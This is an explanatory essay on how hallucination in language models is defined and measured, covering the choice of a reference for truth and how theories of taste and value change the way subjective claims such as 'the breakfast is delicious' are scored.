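# Why hallucination in language models has no simple measure: subjective claims and the choice of a reference for truth

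## What is an answer compared with when a model is said to hallucinate?

In research on language models, hallucination means producing statements that are false or unsupported. To call a statement a hallucination, an evaluator has to compare it with some reference, and the choice of reference can change the verdict. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) begins with an example about Sherlock Holmes. A model is given a passage in which Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London, and is asked where he lives. It replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summarization, where the supplied text is the standard, might call this a hallucination because the reply conflicts with the passage. A researcher who studies open-domain question answering, where a model answers general-knowledge questions without an attached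 document, might call it correct. The two researchers agree on every fact about Holmes but disagree about what to compare the reply with.

A *claim* is a single statement from a model's answer that an evaluator checks separately. The *reference* is what the evaluator checks it against, which may be a document, a stored answer, a database, the web, or an artificial world whose facts the evaluator has specified. An answer is *faithful* (some authors say grounded) if the supplied document supports it, whether or not the document is true. It is *factual* if it is true of the world. The reply about Holmes is factual but, by the summarization researcher's standard, unfaithful.

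The distinction matters in practice for *grounded question answering*, where a model answers a question from documents supplied with the question. Often a system searches a collection for relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers, which is called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). For example, a support chatbot uses RAG when it looks up a company's policy pages before replying to a customer.

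### From source texts to the world

According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), "hallucination" first had a favorable sense in computer vision, where it meant filling in plausible detail, for instance to sharpen a low-resolution image. Machine translation researchers later used the word for a fault: *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) applied it to translations "completely untethered from the source material". The reference was the text to be translated, and nobody had to ask whether that text was true, because a good translation of a false sentence is also false.

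Research on summarization kept this arrangement. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, counted a summary as hallucinated if any stretch of words in it lacked support in the input document. They took 500 BBC articles, each with one-sentence summaries from four models and one from the journalist, and had three annotators mark every unsupported word. All three annotators agreed on at least one such word in 73% to 79% of the models' summaries and in 77% of the journalists'. The journalists' sentences were the introductions to the articles, and often contained true details that the rest of the article did not repeat. For example, one article about the race for mayor of London never gives the year of the election. The journalist's sentence correctly includes "2016", which counts as a hallucination under this definition.

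Chatbots then made the source text optional. Someone who asks a general assistant about Thomas Edison supplies no document to compare the answer with. For this reason, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) reworked the older classification in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*. Their *factuality hallucination* is a claim that conflicts with real-world facts or that nobody can verify against them. Their *faithfulness hallucination* is a departure from the user's instructions, the supplied context or the answer's own logic. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", with no mention of a source. As a typical example, the accompanying paper, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), reports that a leading open model gave three different wrong dates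 for Kalai's birthday in three attempts.

The older usage persists alongside the newer one, and a third reference, the model's training data, is also in use. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates hallucination from factuality. It argues that an authority on what is true of the world is hard to define and sometimes controversial, so it counts an output as a hallucination only if it is inconsistent with what the model had access to, in training or in the input. If a user asks a model in late 2024 for the latest Summer Olympics, and the model, whose training data ends in September 2023, names Tokyo, it is wrong because the Paris games have taken place, but by this definition it has not hallucinated. A model does hallucinate if it answers Paris when asked where the 2024 Olympics took place according to a document that places them on Mars.

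*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) likewise defines a hallucination as a claim that the training data does not support. This reference is hard to use because outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data. Bang and colleagues build part of their test from Wikipedia because they assume that most advanced models were trained on it.

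Authors also disagree on whether an error must be confident or plausible to count as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) found in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that only 35% of the papers they audited define it that way.

### Contradicted claims and unsupported claims

A claim can fail against any reference in more than one way. One text *entails* another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. A claim is *contradicted* if it cannot be true when the reference is true, and *unsupported* if the reference does not entail it. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares labels for faithfulness with labels for factual correctness, and notes that being unsupported is strictly weaker than being contradicted. If the reference is consistent, every contradicted claim is also unsupported, but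 many claims are unsupported without being contradicted.

Ji and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, a news text reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a summary gives the year as 2021. They call this error *intrinsic* because the text contradicts it. In the second, a text reports that a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely within the year, although clinical trials have begun, and the summary adds that China has already started trials. They call this addition *extrinsic* because the text neither confirms it nor rules it out. They point out that such an addition may be true, and even helpful as background.

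In the BBC study, Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous, so missing support was a fairly good sign of error for those systems. However, the one model of the four that had first trained on a large body of general text produced summaries that were unfaithful yet factual 7.8% of the time, against 2.6% to 5.4% for the others. If the pattern holds, a model with wider knowledge adds more true details, and missing support becomes a poorer sign of error. The models of 2020 had very little knowledge by present standards, so the 90% figure can't be assumed to hold for current models.

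Tests differ on whether a claim counts as a hallucination when the reference neither supports nor contradicts it. The annotation guidelines in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark for image descriptions, generally count new factual information that the annotator cannot verify from the picture. Under these guidelines, "This is a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination if the picture shows a generic tropical beach, even if it was taken in Thailand, but "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), which studies language models as graders of other models' answers, uses separate prompts for contradiction and fabrication. Its contradiction prompt tells the grader not to count claims that are merely unsupported.

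"Intrinsic" and "extrinsic" would be handy labels for this distinction if authors meant the same things by them.

| | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Misrepresents material taken from the document | Adds material that the document does not contain |
| Ji and colleagues | Contradicts the source | The source neither supports nor contradicts it |
| Bang and colleagues | Contradicts the input or lacks support in it | Inconsistent with the training data |
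| Kalai and colleagues | Contradicts the user's prompt | Contradicts the training data or external reality |

These definitions can classify the same claim differently. One model in the BBC study described the politician Zac Goldsmith as a "former London mayoral candidate". Maynez and colleagues class this as intrinsic because the model built the phrase from material in the article, though they observe only that the article does not confirm it. Ji and colleagues class a claim as extrinsic if the source neither confirms nor contradicts it. The sentence about Chinese vaccine trials is extrinsic under their definition, but it can count as intrinsic under Bang and colleagues' definition because the input does not support it. If the sentence is true and the training data does not conflict with it, it is not a hallucination under Kalai and colleagues' definition. The terms "contradicted" and "unsupported",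 followed by the name of the reference, are safer than "intrinsic" and "extrinsic".

### A definition with the reference left open

Liu and colleagues try to bring all these usages under one definition by leaving the reference as a blank that each evaluator must fill in. An evaluator has to specify four things:

- **The reference world**, *W*, which fixes what counts as true. Formally it consists of a set of possible states of the world, a set of possible interaction histories (instructions, dialogue, logs) and a set of rules about which states can go with which histories. In practice it can be a document, a database, a simulator or a running program.
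- **The view function**, *V*, which picks out the part of that world that bears on a given input. In the worked examples it describes what the model can see, such as the full article, a few retrieved documents or nothing.
- **The conflict policy**, *P*, which settles which source wins when sources disagree.
- **The truth function**, *T*, which takes the input *x* and a claim *c* and returns one of three values: true, false or unknown.

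An answer contains a hallucination, relative to *W* and *P*, if and only if *T* returns false for at least one of its claims. In the Holmes case, the claim that Holmes has no address is false if *W* is the passage and the passage takes precedence in every conflict, but true if *W* is the real world.

The view function exists because a model can be wrong about things it had no chance to look up. Suppose a model is given no documents and asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. If it names Haruki Murakami, it has hallucinated, because the winner was Jon Fosse. The model's view of the reference world was empty, but its answer was still false in that world.

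A longer example shows how the conflict policy applies. A user writes that Freedonia lies on the east coast, above New York, and asks for its capital. The system retrieves a Wikipedia article from 2020 that describes Freedonia, from the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, as a fictional country with no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, that Freedstadt lies on the eastern coast, and that Freedonia has two million inhabitants. Liu and colleagues take the whole retrieval collection plus general world knowledge as the reference world, and the model can see the retrieved article. Under their policy, retrieved documents override both the model's memory and the rest of the prompt, including the user's mistaken premise. The truth function therefore returns false for the capital and its location, and unknown for the population. One false claim is enough for the answer to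 count as a hallucination.

Now suppose the policy is that the user's premise takes precedence, as it might in an app for making up stories. Freedonia then counts as a real place on the east coast, and neither the prompt nor the article names its capital. The claim that the capital is Freedstadt becomes unknown, as does the claim about where Freedstadt is. The same answer now passes because none of its claims is false.

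The label for the population is also open to dispute. Freedonia has no real capital because it is fictional, and by the same reasoning it has no real population. Liu and colleagues reply that its population within the fiction is unknown. They are then judging the population claim by the world of the film and the capital claim by the real world. If experts can switch worlds between two claims in an example they wrote to illustrate the method, annotators will do the same in ordinary work.

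The definition also excludes some errors that people loosely call hallucinations. Liu and colleagues describe an agent (a model that acts on web pages) told to click "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If the agent reports that it is clicking the Submit button, it has hallucinated, because it has asserted something false about the page. If it describes the page correctly but then clicks the wrong button, it has made a planning error.

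Before the formula can be applied, someone has to break the answer into claims. Liu and colleagues leave the method to whoever designs the test, but they ask that it preserve hedges, so that "X is likely true" does not become "X is true". Their definition does not cover such hedges unless the model gives something falsifiable, such as a probability of 70%.

### Where the definition needs help

The summarization definition does not fit easily under Liu and colleagues' definition, which they say subsumes the earlier ones. Their truth function returns false only where the reference rules a claim out, whereas Maynez and colleagues counted as a hallucination every claim that the document failed to support. The article about the London election does not rule out 2016. An evaluator can get the older result by adding a rule that the article is complete, so that anything missing from it is false,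 as Liu and colleagues do in their summarization example. But the evaluator must then mark a correct year as false. The rule is also hard to reconcile with their advice to label a claim that nobody can evaluate as unknown or ambiguous, and not to treat it automatically as a hallucination.

A *hallucination rate* is the share of claims, or of answers, that a test labels as hallucinated, so it depends on what the test counts. Two of the three claims about Freedonia count under Liu and colleagues' definition and policy, but all three count under a test that also includes unsupported claims. Many tests for document-based answers use this stricter standard, so their rates measure a different quantity from the rates of tests that count only falsehoods.

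The other difficulty is choosing the reference world. This is easy for a chess position, because the board and the rules settle whether White can take the black queen in one move, and a program can compute the label. Liu and several of the same colleagues built a benchmark, *HalluWorld* (2026), on such fully specified settings, including chess, grid worlds and tasks at a computer terminal. General questions about the world have no fully specified reference. For those, Liu and colleagues suggest a bounded and dated substitute, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. They accept that the test then measures consistency with the substitute rather than truth. They also concede that the policy for handling conflicts between sources can be subjective.

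A snapshot of Wikipedia is an adequate reference for birthdays and prize winners, but it is much less useful for a *subjective claim*, whose truth, if it has one, depends on someone's standard, taste or viewpoint. The main kind is the *evaluative claim*, a claim that something is good, bad, beautiful or suitable. Reiter's *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* gives a mild example from tourism, in which a text describes an attraction 10 km away as "close". A database can supply the distance, but deciding whether the attraction is close requires a rule, such as counting anything within 5 km as close, and a walker and a driver would write different rules. Without a rule, the truth function can only return unknown. Liu and colleagues' definition then allows the claim, while a test that counts unsupported claims marks it as a hallucination unless the document also calls the place close.

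## Can an opinion or an evaluation be true or false?

People call a claim subjective for several reasons, some of which don't affect whether anyone can check it. One is that the claim is about somebody's mind. "Critics disliked the film" is about minds, but anyone can check it by reading the reviews. "The film is bad" is harder to check because its truth seems to depend on a standard for judging films. Two people with different standards could agree about the plot, the acting and the reviews and still disagree about whether the film is bad.

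People also call a claim "a matter of opinion" merely because others dispute it. *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste* (Lasersohn, 2005) gives the example of someone who tastes a chili and concludes that it contains pork. Another diner may reject that opinion, but whether the chili contains pork is a matter of fact. Other disputes are about definitions. Reiter describes readers of a basketball report who disagreed about whether "The Bucks' frontcourt did most of the damage" was a hallucination, because some took a frontcourt to be three players and others two. Agreement doesn't make a claim objective either. Almost everyone likes the smell of fresh bread, but "fresh bread smells good" still depends on human tastes.

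Hallucination tests have trouble with claims that depend on a standard, taste or viewpoint. From here on, "subjective" refers only to such claims. A claim is *objective* if its truth does not depend on any of these, even if nobody can find out whether it is true. For example, the number of birds flying over London at noon yesterday is an objective matter, though nobody counted them.

### Taste, distance, morals and law

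Lasersohn calls words like "fun" and "tasty" *predicates of personal taste*. People who have tried a food have an authority about whether it is tasty that they don't have about its color. Someone who calls a car red may be wrong because they are color-blind. But Lasersohn thinks someone with an unusual sense of taste who tries some chili and likes it is justified in calling it tasty.

"Close" works differently, because it describes a position on a scale that everyone accepts, distance. The example of an attraction 10 km away comes from *Real-World Summarization*, in which Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) studied short hotel highlights that a language model wrote from longer descriptions. They do not count praise such as "a local gem" as an error, even if the description contains nothing like it, and they tell annotators to class quietness as "not checkable" if the description never mentions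 it. They use "close", said of somewhere 10 km away, to illustrate the category "misleading", which covers information from the description that the highlight presents in a way that changes its meaning. However, they pose this case as a question and do not say at what distance an attraction stops being close.

Two annotators who looked at the same highlight rarely marked the same words. Their overlap was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement, even when the type of error they chose was ignored. Schmidtová and colleagues concluded that crowd workers are unsuited to tasks that combine long inputs with potentially subjective judgments. But only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, and many seem to have marked a phrase because they could not find its source in a long description, so we can't tell from this study how much of the disagreement came from subjectivity.

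Even careful annotators would have trouble with 10 km, since it is a borderline case of "close". The main theories of vagueness treat borderline cases differently:

- **Epistemicists**, such as Timothy Williamson, hold that a vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can know. The claim that the attraction is close is then true or false, but no annotator could find out which.
- **Supervaluationists** count a claim as true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making the vague word precise. If acceptable cutoffs for a tourist run from 2 to 15 km, an attraction 500 m away is close and one 40 km away is not, but the claim about the one at 10 km is neither true nor false. Sassoon, in *Restricted Quantification over Tastes*, extends this approach to "tasty".
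- **Degree theorists** give the claim a value between 0 (false) and 1 (true), such as 0.4.
- **Contextualists** about vagueness hold that the cutoff shifts with the conversation, so that the same 10 km may count as close in one exchange and not in another.

A speaker can also use a vague word to set the standard for applying it. If everyone in the room already knows the physicist Richard Feynman's height, a speaker who says "Feynman is tall" can only be telling them what counts as tall. *Negotiating Taste* (Barker, 2013) treats disputes about taste the same way, as disputes about which standards apply.

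A published cutoff lets annotators label "close" consistently, but a cutoff for "delicious" would need an agreed ranking of foods, and people disagree about how to rank them.

Moral and aesthetic evaluations, such as "the company treated its workers unfairly" or "Matisse was a better artist than Picasso", also lack an agreed ranking. But people are more willing to argue about them than about matters of taste, and to suppose that someone else might know better. Lasersohn notes a similar difference in judgments of wine. A drinker might defer to a connoisseur about a wine's quality, but would rarely call a wine they disliked tasty because an expert said it was. Lasersohn's theory covers only "fun" and "tasty" and leaves "good" and "beautiful" open. A rule for evaluating food reviews may likewise not suit claims about justice.

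Mik argues in *The Ground Truth about Legal Hallucinations* that tasks such as answering legal questions or drafting contracts often have no single accepted ground truth, because it can be hard to say unequivocally what the law is. Mik concludes that, in practice, nobody can reliably measure hallucination in such cases. By contrast, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, define a legal hallucination as output "not consistent with legal facts" and report how often language models produce it across courts and periods.

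Both can be right about different claims. If a chatbot states that Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the 2015 US Supreme Court decision on same-sex marriage, the court's records show that she joined the majority, so the claim is false. No comparable record settles whether a delivery two weeks late entitles the buyer to cancel a contract that requires delivery "within a reasonable time". Mik's conclusion therefore seems too strong for a whole legal answer, which usually contains some claims about names, dates and outcomes. It is more convincing for claims about what the law requires, which may be the claims a client most needs.

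The lack of an accepted answer also does not show that there is no correct one. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but Hart thought it left open whether it covers roller skates, so a judge would have to decide. Ronald Dworkin replied that even hard cases usually have a right answer, which follows from the principles that best justify the existing law. On Dworkin's view, a chatbot's claim about roller skates may be false before any court has ruled on it, while on Hart's view it may be neither true nor false until then.

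### Can two people disagree without either being wrong?

Suppose a travel assistant tells a user that a hotel's breakfast is delicious. Ana has eaten it and agrees. Ben has eaten it too and thinks it is not delicious. Both can taste normally and understand the word. They seem to disagree without either being mistaken.

Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, gives this situation an exact definition. A *faultless disagreement* occurs when one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. Kölbel then gives a short proof that there are none. Applied to the breakfast, it runs as follows:

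1. Ana believes that the breakfast is delicious, and Ben believes that it is not.
2. Suppose it is delicious. Then Ben believes something untrue.
3. Suppose instead that it is not delicious. Then Ana believes something untrue.
4. It is a mistake to believe something untrue.
5. So either Ana or Ben has made a mistake.

Besides ordinary logic, the proof assumes only step 4 and that "it is true that the breakfast is delicious" holds exactly when the breakfast is delicious. Changing the logic doesn't help much. Crispin Wright proposed intuitionistic logic, in which it doesn't follow that one of the two must be wrong. But Kölbel shows that even in this logic, it follows that it is false that neither is wrong.

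If Ana and Ben both seem blameless, we have to reject an assumption, deny that they really disagree, or explain why they only seem blameless. The main philosophical positions about value differ in which option they choose.

### Realism and error theory

*Realists* about value accept the proof. They hold that there is a fact about whether the breakfast is delicious, so either Ana or Ben is wrong, even if nobody can find out which. The best argument for realism is that it takes evaluative language at face value. People reply "that's false" to evaluations and draw logical conclusions from them, just as they do with claims about train times.

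Kölbel mainly objects that plain realism leaves out an obvious difference between disagreements about fact and disagreements about taste. Two people who disagree about how many people are in a room assume that one of them has miscounted, and they count again. They don't assume that either is mistaken when they disagree about whether sardines are tasty. Some realists answer that people can be blameless and still be wrong. *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement* (Hu, 2020) defends the view that one side believes something false although both have followed the norms for forming beliefs. *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism* (Schafer, 2011) argues that the kind of faultlessness we find in matters of taste is compatible with realism.

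Kölbel finds this puzzling. If Ben has tasted the food, understands the word and has overlooked nothing, it is hard to see how his method could have led him to a false belief. The objection is stronger for food than for morals, where a careful person may still lack relevant experience or fail to imagine someone else's position.

*Error theorists* agree with realists about what evaluations mean but deny that anything in the world could make them true. The best-known version is J. L. Mackie's, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), which mainly concerns moral values. Lecture notes from Harvard (2018) divide his argument into a claim about concepts and a claim about the world. The first is that moral words attribute an *objectively prescriptive* quality, one that demands action whatever anyone wants. The second is that nothing has such a quality, because it would be "utterly different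 from anything else in the universe". *The Argument from Queerness* explains that the objection does not rest on strangeness alone, since quarks and black holes are strange too. Mackie's defenders argue that objective values, unlike quarks, have no place in the best scientific account of the world.

Mackie also argued that the best explanation for how much people disagree about morality is that there are no objective moral facts (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2019). This argument from disagreement is weaker than the argument from strangeness, because people also disagree at length about matters of fact, such as the causes of a war.

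The usual objection to error theory targets its first step. Kalf points out that Mackie derives this step from an analysis of moral concepts, so it fails if ordinary speakers mean something less demanding. They surely do when they call a breakfast delicious, since few of them mean that everyone has a reason to eat it. Whether Mackie even held the theory is disputed. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* argues that he was not a moral nihilist of any kind.

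An error theorist about food would have to label both "the breakfast is delicious" and "the breakfast is disgusting" false, so an assistant could not avoid the label by changing its verdict on the food.

### Expressivism and the Frege-Geach problem

*Expressivists* hold that an evaluation does not describe anything. A. J. Ayer compared "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" with "You stole that money" spoken in a tone of horror. On this view, when Ana calls the breakfast delicious, she is doing something close to smacking her lips. This explains why it would be odd for her to call it delicious and add that she hates it, and why no investigation of the breakfast seems able to settle whether it is delicious.

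Calling something fun or delicious differs from making a noise of pleasure because a listener can sensibly deny it. Lasersohn observes that Mary can reply "That's not true!" if John says "This is fun!" on a roller coaster, but that the same reply would make no sense if he had just shouted "Whee!"

There is also a logical objection, which philosophers call the Frege-Geach problem after Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach. Consider this argument:

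- If the breakfast is delicious, the guests will come back.
- The breakfast is delicious.
- So the guests will come back.

The argument is clearly valid. But someone who asserts the first line isn't expressing a liking for the breakfast, and may never have tasted it. If "the breakfast is delicious" gets its meaning from the liking it expresses, it must mean different things in the first and second lines. The argument would then rely on an ambiguity and be invalid.

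Later expressivists, such as Simon Blackburn, tried to build a logic for attitudes that would make such arguments valid. Kölbel replies that this does not rescue faultless disagreement, because any logic that counts Ana and Ben as disagreeing can also be used to restate the proof without the word "true". Step 4 becomes "if the breakfast is not delicious, it is a mistake to judge that it is", which an expressivist with such a logic will surely accept. Ayer's simpler version avoids the proof, but only by giving up the idea that Ana and Ben contradict each other.

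The simpler version implies that "the breakfast is delicious" is neither true nor false. A hallucination test would be wrong to label it "unknown", because there is nothing to know. An evaluator would also have to split sentences that mix factual claims with evaluations. In "The hotel serves a delicious breakfast from seven", the evaluator would have to keep the claim about breakfast hours, which can be false, and discard the praise. A conditional such as "if the breakfast is delicious, the guests will come back" is harder to split, for the reason that Frege and Geach give.

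### Contextualism

*Contextualists* hold that "delicious" leaves something unsaid. "I am a doctor" is true when a doctor says it and false when a plumber does, because "I" refers to a different person each time. On the simplest contextualist view, "the breakfast is delicious" means roughly "the breakfast is delicious to me". Ana and Ben are then both right, and the proof fails at its first step, because neither believes the negation of what the other believes.

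People often say whose taste they mean, which supports this view. Lasersohn, for example, quotes a gardening article that describes some plants as "tasty to hungry deer". The view also explains why Ana needs to know only her own reaction to speak.

The main objection to treating an evaluation as a statement of the speaker's preference is that it makes disagreement disappear. Suppose John says "I'm a doctor" and Mary replies "No, I'm not a doctor!" Her "No" makes no sense, because the two statements are compatible. By contrast, "No, the chili is not tasty" is a normal reply to "The chili is tasty." Kölbel adds an example about changing one's mind. On Monday someone believes that Matisse is better than Picasso, and also "I prefer Matisse". By Wednesday, after looking at more paintings, that person thinks the first belief was false and the second was true. If the two beliefs had the same content,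 this would be a mistake, but it seems sensible.

A contextualist can respond that the unmentioned taste belongs to a group, so that "delicious" means "delicious to most guests". People assume something close to this when they check praise against average ratings. Lasersohn's counterexample is a man who greatly enjoys cataloguing his paper clip collection. He can truthfully say "This is fun!" while knowing that nobody else would enjoy it. Similarly, a woman who has just hated a roller coaster will not decide it was fun because a survey shows that most riders enjoyed it.

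Barker replies in defense of contextualism that Ana and Ben are disputing the standard, so truth does not need to vary from judge to judge. Lasersohn objects that we report such disputes as disputes about the thing itself. "John thinks that roller coasters are fun, but Mary thinks that they are not" seems to describe a disagreement about roller coasters, not about how to use a word.

### Relativism

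*Relativists* try to keep both the disagreement and the blamelessness. They hold that Ana and Ben are talking about the same proposition, which is true relative to Ana and false relative to Ben. Kölbel therefore proposes changing step 4 of the proof, so that a belief is mistaken if it is untrue in the believer's own *perspective*. A perspective is a function that assigns truth values to propositions. Ana's belief is true in her perspective and Ben's is true in his, so neither has made a mistake.

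Lasersohn's version uses a formal theory of meaning. Theories of this kind commonly treat the content of a sentence as something that is true or false relative to a possible world and a time. "It is raining in Paris" is true in some possible situations and at some times, and false in others. Lasersohn adds a third element, the *judge*. The content of "the breakfast is delicious" becomes a function *p* that takes a judge, a time and a world and returns true or false:

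- *p*(Ana, now, actual world) = true
- *p*(Ben, now, actual world) = false

For the content of "the breakfast is not delicious", the two values are reversed. Two contents contradict each other if no combination of judge, time and world makes both true, as is the case for the contents of Ana's and Ben's statements. But each statement is true when the judge is the person who makes it. Adding "for Ben" to the sentence sets the judge to Ben, whoever is speaking. To separate taste from opinions about facts, the theory uses a special rule that requires the value of "the chili contains pork" to be the same for every judge.

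The situation does not determine who the judge is. Lasersohn thinks that people normally judge from their own point of view, whether they are making a claim or assessing someone else's, but that they sometimes take another person's. A parent who says that a merry-go-round was fun usually means that their child enjoyed it, and someone who says "Come on! It'll be fun!" is predicting that the listener will enjoy it. People can also take nobody's point of view, in which case the sentence has no truth value.

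The philosopher John MacFarlane developed another version, which *Relativism* (2011) explains with an example. Joe loves Vegemite and says that a Vegemite sandwich is tasty, while Sasha despises Vegemite. MacFarlane distinguishes the *context of use*, in which Joe speaks, from the *context of assessment*, in which somebody evaluates what Joe said. He judges the statement's accuracy by the assessor's taste, whereas contextualists judge it by the speaker's. Joe's statement is therefore accurate when Joe assesses it and inaccurate when Sasha does. If Joe comes to hate Vegemite, he will be right to call his earlier belief wrong. The person who changes his mind about Matisse is right for the same reason.

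One could accept Lasersohn's idea that a content is true only relative to a taste, but hold that the speaker's taste always settles whether a statement is accurate. Every statement would then have a single truth value, and the view would be a form of contextualism. MacFarlane reserves the name "relativism" for views on which the accuracy of a particular statement varies with the assessor. *Relativism* counts Lasersohn's theory among these because it lets the person who assesses a statement determine the judge.

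*Disagreement, relativism and doxastic revision* objects that a faultless disagreement never gives either side a reason to reconsider, though giving such reasons is part of what disagreement normally does. Huw Price similarly argued that people need to treat disagreement as a sign of error, because this leads them to argue and so to pool what they know. Kölbel agrees about questions such as how many chairs are in a room, but thinks a sensible language also has room for topics on which disagreement need not be a sign of error. For example, parents let a child call chocolate ice cream delicious even if they dislike it themselves, but they would correct a child who called it delicious and then had no wish to eat it.

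Relativism seems to fit ordinary talk about food better than the other positions, but it is much less attractive for moral claims. Few people who condemn slavery would accept that "slavery is permissible" is true relative to a slaveholder.

### Which label does a test give?

Suppose the travel assistant's answer contains four claims: breakfast starts at seven, the pool is on the roof, the breakfast is delicious, and the lobby is beautiful. The first is true and the second is false. The hallucination rate, as the share of claims that are false, then depends on whether the evaluator thinks value judgments like the last two are true, false, or neither.

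| Position | Label for "the breakfast is delicious" | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | True or false, the same for everyone | 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on the facts about value |
| Error theory | False | 75% |
| Expressivism (Ayer's version) | Not a candidate for truth | 50%, because only two claims remain |
| Contextualism | True or false, depending on whose taste the speaker means | 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on that taste |
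| Relativism | True for some judges and false for others | A separate rate for each judge, from 25% to 75% |

An evaluator who labels the two evaluations "unknown" must still decide how to count them. Keeping them in the total without counting them as hallucinations gives a rate of 25%, the same as if both were true. Leaving them out gives 50%, the expressivist's rate. A test that counts every unsupported claim as a hallucination, and uses a document that contains no praise, gives 75%, the error theorist's rate. Each rule gives the same score even if the evaluator believes none of these theories and chose the rule only because it was convenient.

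Another apparent solution is to replace "the breakfast is delicious" with "guests praised the breakfast", which anyone can check against the reviews. That is reasonable to measure, but only a contextualist who reads "delicious" as "delicious to the guests" can treat the two claims as the same, and Kölbel's example about Matisse is a reason to think they differ. An evaluator could instead report evaluations separately from other claims, which at least makes the choice visible. The evaluator would then need a way to recognize evaluations, and a list of words like "tasty" may not be enough. Davies (2021) argues in *Faultless Disagreement Contextualism* against the common assumption that faultless disagreement arises only with special kinds of expression.

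The formal theories suggest one way to get a definite label. Liu and colleagues' definition of hallucination asks the evaluator to specify a reference world, and the evaluator could add a judge to it, such as a named person or a panel. Lasersohn mentions that a set of criteria could also serve as the judge, which would allow that wine might be tasty even if nobody liked it. With a judge in place, "the breakfast is delicious" is true or false, and annotators can look up the answer or ask for it. A realist would point out that the judge might be wrong, and that the test then measures agreement with the judge. For a travel assistant, the natural judge is the person who will eat the breakfast, as in "It'll be fun!" The same sentence, sent to Ana and to Ben, would then be correct for one of them and a hallucination for the other.

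## How do hallucination tests score subjective claims?

An evaluator who chooses a judge for subjective claims has to find out that judge's opinion of everything the claims describe, such as each breakfast or lobby. Applying one rule to all subjective claims is easier, but existing tests differ in which rule they use.

Suppose a document describes a hotel with 40 rooms of 18 square meters each and a guest rating of 8.1 out of 10. A model writes that the hotel has 40 rooms, opened in 1998, has spacious rooms and is charming. The document supports the number of rooms. It does not give the opening year, so a test that counts unsupported claims as hallucinations would count the year, even if it is correct. The hallucination rate also depends on how the evaluator scores "spacious" and "charming".

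| Rule for "spacious" and "charming" | Claims in the total | Hallucinations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 2 | The year | 50% |
| Count them unless the document states them | 4 | The year, "spacious" and "charming" | 75% |
| Accept them on looser evidence | 4 | The year | 25% |

Some tests instead fail a whole answer if any claim in it fails. This answer would fail under every rule because of the year. Without the year, it would fail only under the rule that fails subjective claims the document doesn't state.

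### Dropping claims that nobody can check

The argument for dropping a subjective claim is that no evidence could settle it, so any label would be arbitrary. A hallucination test that drops such claims must first separate them from the checkable ones. *AFaCTA* (Ni, Shi and colleagues, 2024) gives detailed instructions for a related task, finding the sentences in political speeches and tweets that a fact-checker could check, though its system does not detect hallucinations.

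Under one set of annotation guidelines, a statement is verifiable if it contains enough specific information to guide a fact-checker. In the guidelines' examples, "Birmingham is small" is not verifiable because it gives no standard of size. "Birmingham is small, compared to London" is better, but a fact-checker would not know whether to compare areas or populations. Adding "in population size" makes the comparison clear. "The pizza is delicious" presents no fact to check. Annotators who are unsure whether a sentence is verifiable judge whether it is closer to checkable fact or to opinion.

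Ni and colleagues do not exclude a sentence just because it contains words that signal an opinion. They keep "I believe hydroxychloroquine cures COVID" because it makes the same medical claim as it would without "I believe", and the claim can do harm either way. They also keep sentences that mix opinion with fact, such as a governor's thanks to "my wife of 34 years", which includes the length of the marriage.

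Ni and colleagues' treatment of "MIT is one of the best universities in the world" is more doubtful. They accept that it may only express a feeling, but class it as verifiable because a fact-checker could consult rankings and surveys. However, someone who thinks universities should be judged by their teaching could accept every published ranking and still deny that MIT is among the best. The fact-checker would be checking whether MIT ranks highly, which is a different claim, just as "guests praised the breakfast" differs from "the breakfast is delicious". They make the opposite mistake when they class Donald Trump's preference for well-done steak with ketchup as unverifiable, although it is a fact about one man's tastes and a waiter could probably confirm it. A test for specific information therefore keeps some subjective claims and drops some objective ones.

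Under these guidelines, "charming" would be treated like the pizza example and "spacious" like "Birmingham is small", which gives the hotel answer a rate of 50%. Valjakka and colleagues also ignore such claims in their rule for factual correctness. A claim counts as a hallucination only if the reference contradicts it or if it is both verifiable and untrue.

### Counting them as hallucinations

Mastra's *HallucinationMetric*, a scoring tool for developers of AI applications, has the strictest rule. According to its documentation, the tool treats subjective claims as hallucinations "unless explicitly supported" by the supplied context. That page describes an older version, but Mastra's newer documentation keeps the rule. One company's documentation doesn't show how common the rule is, but developers can get it ready-made.

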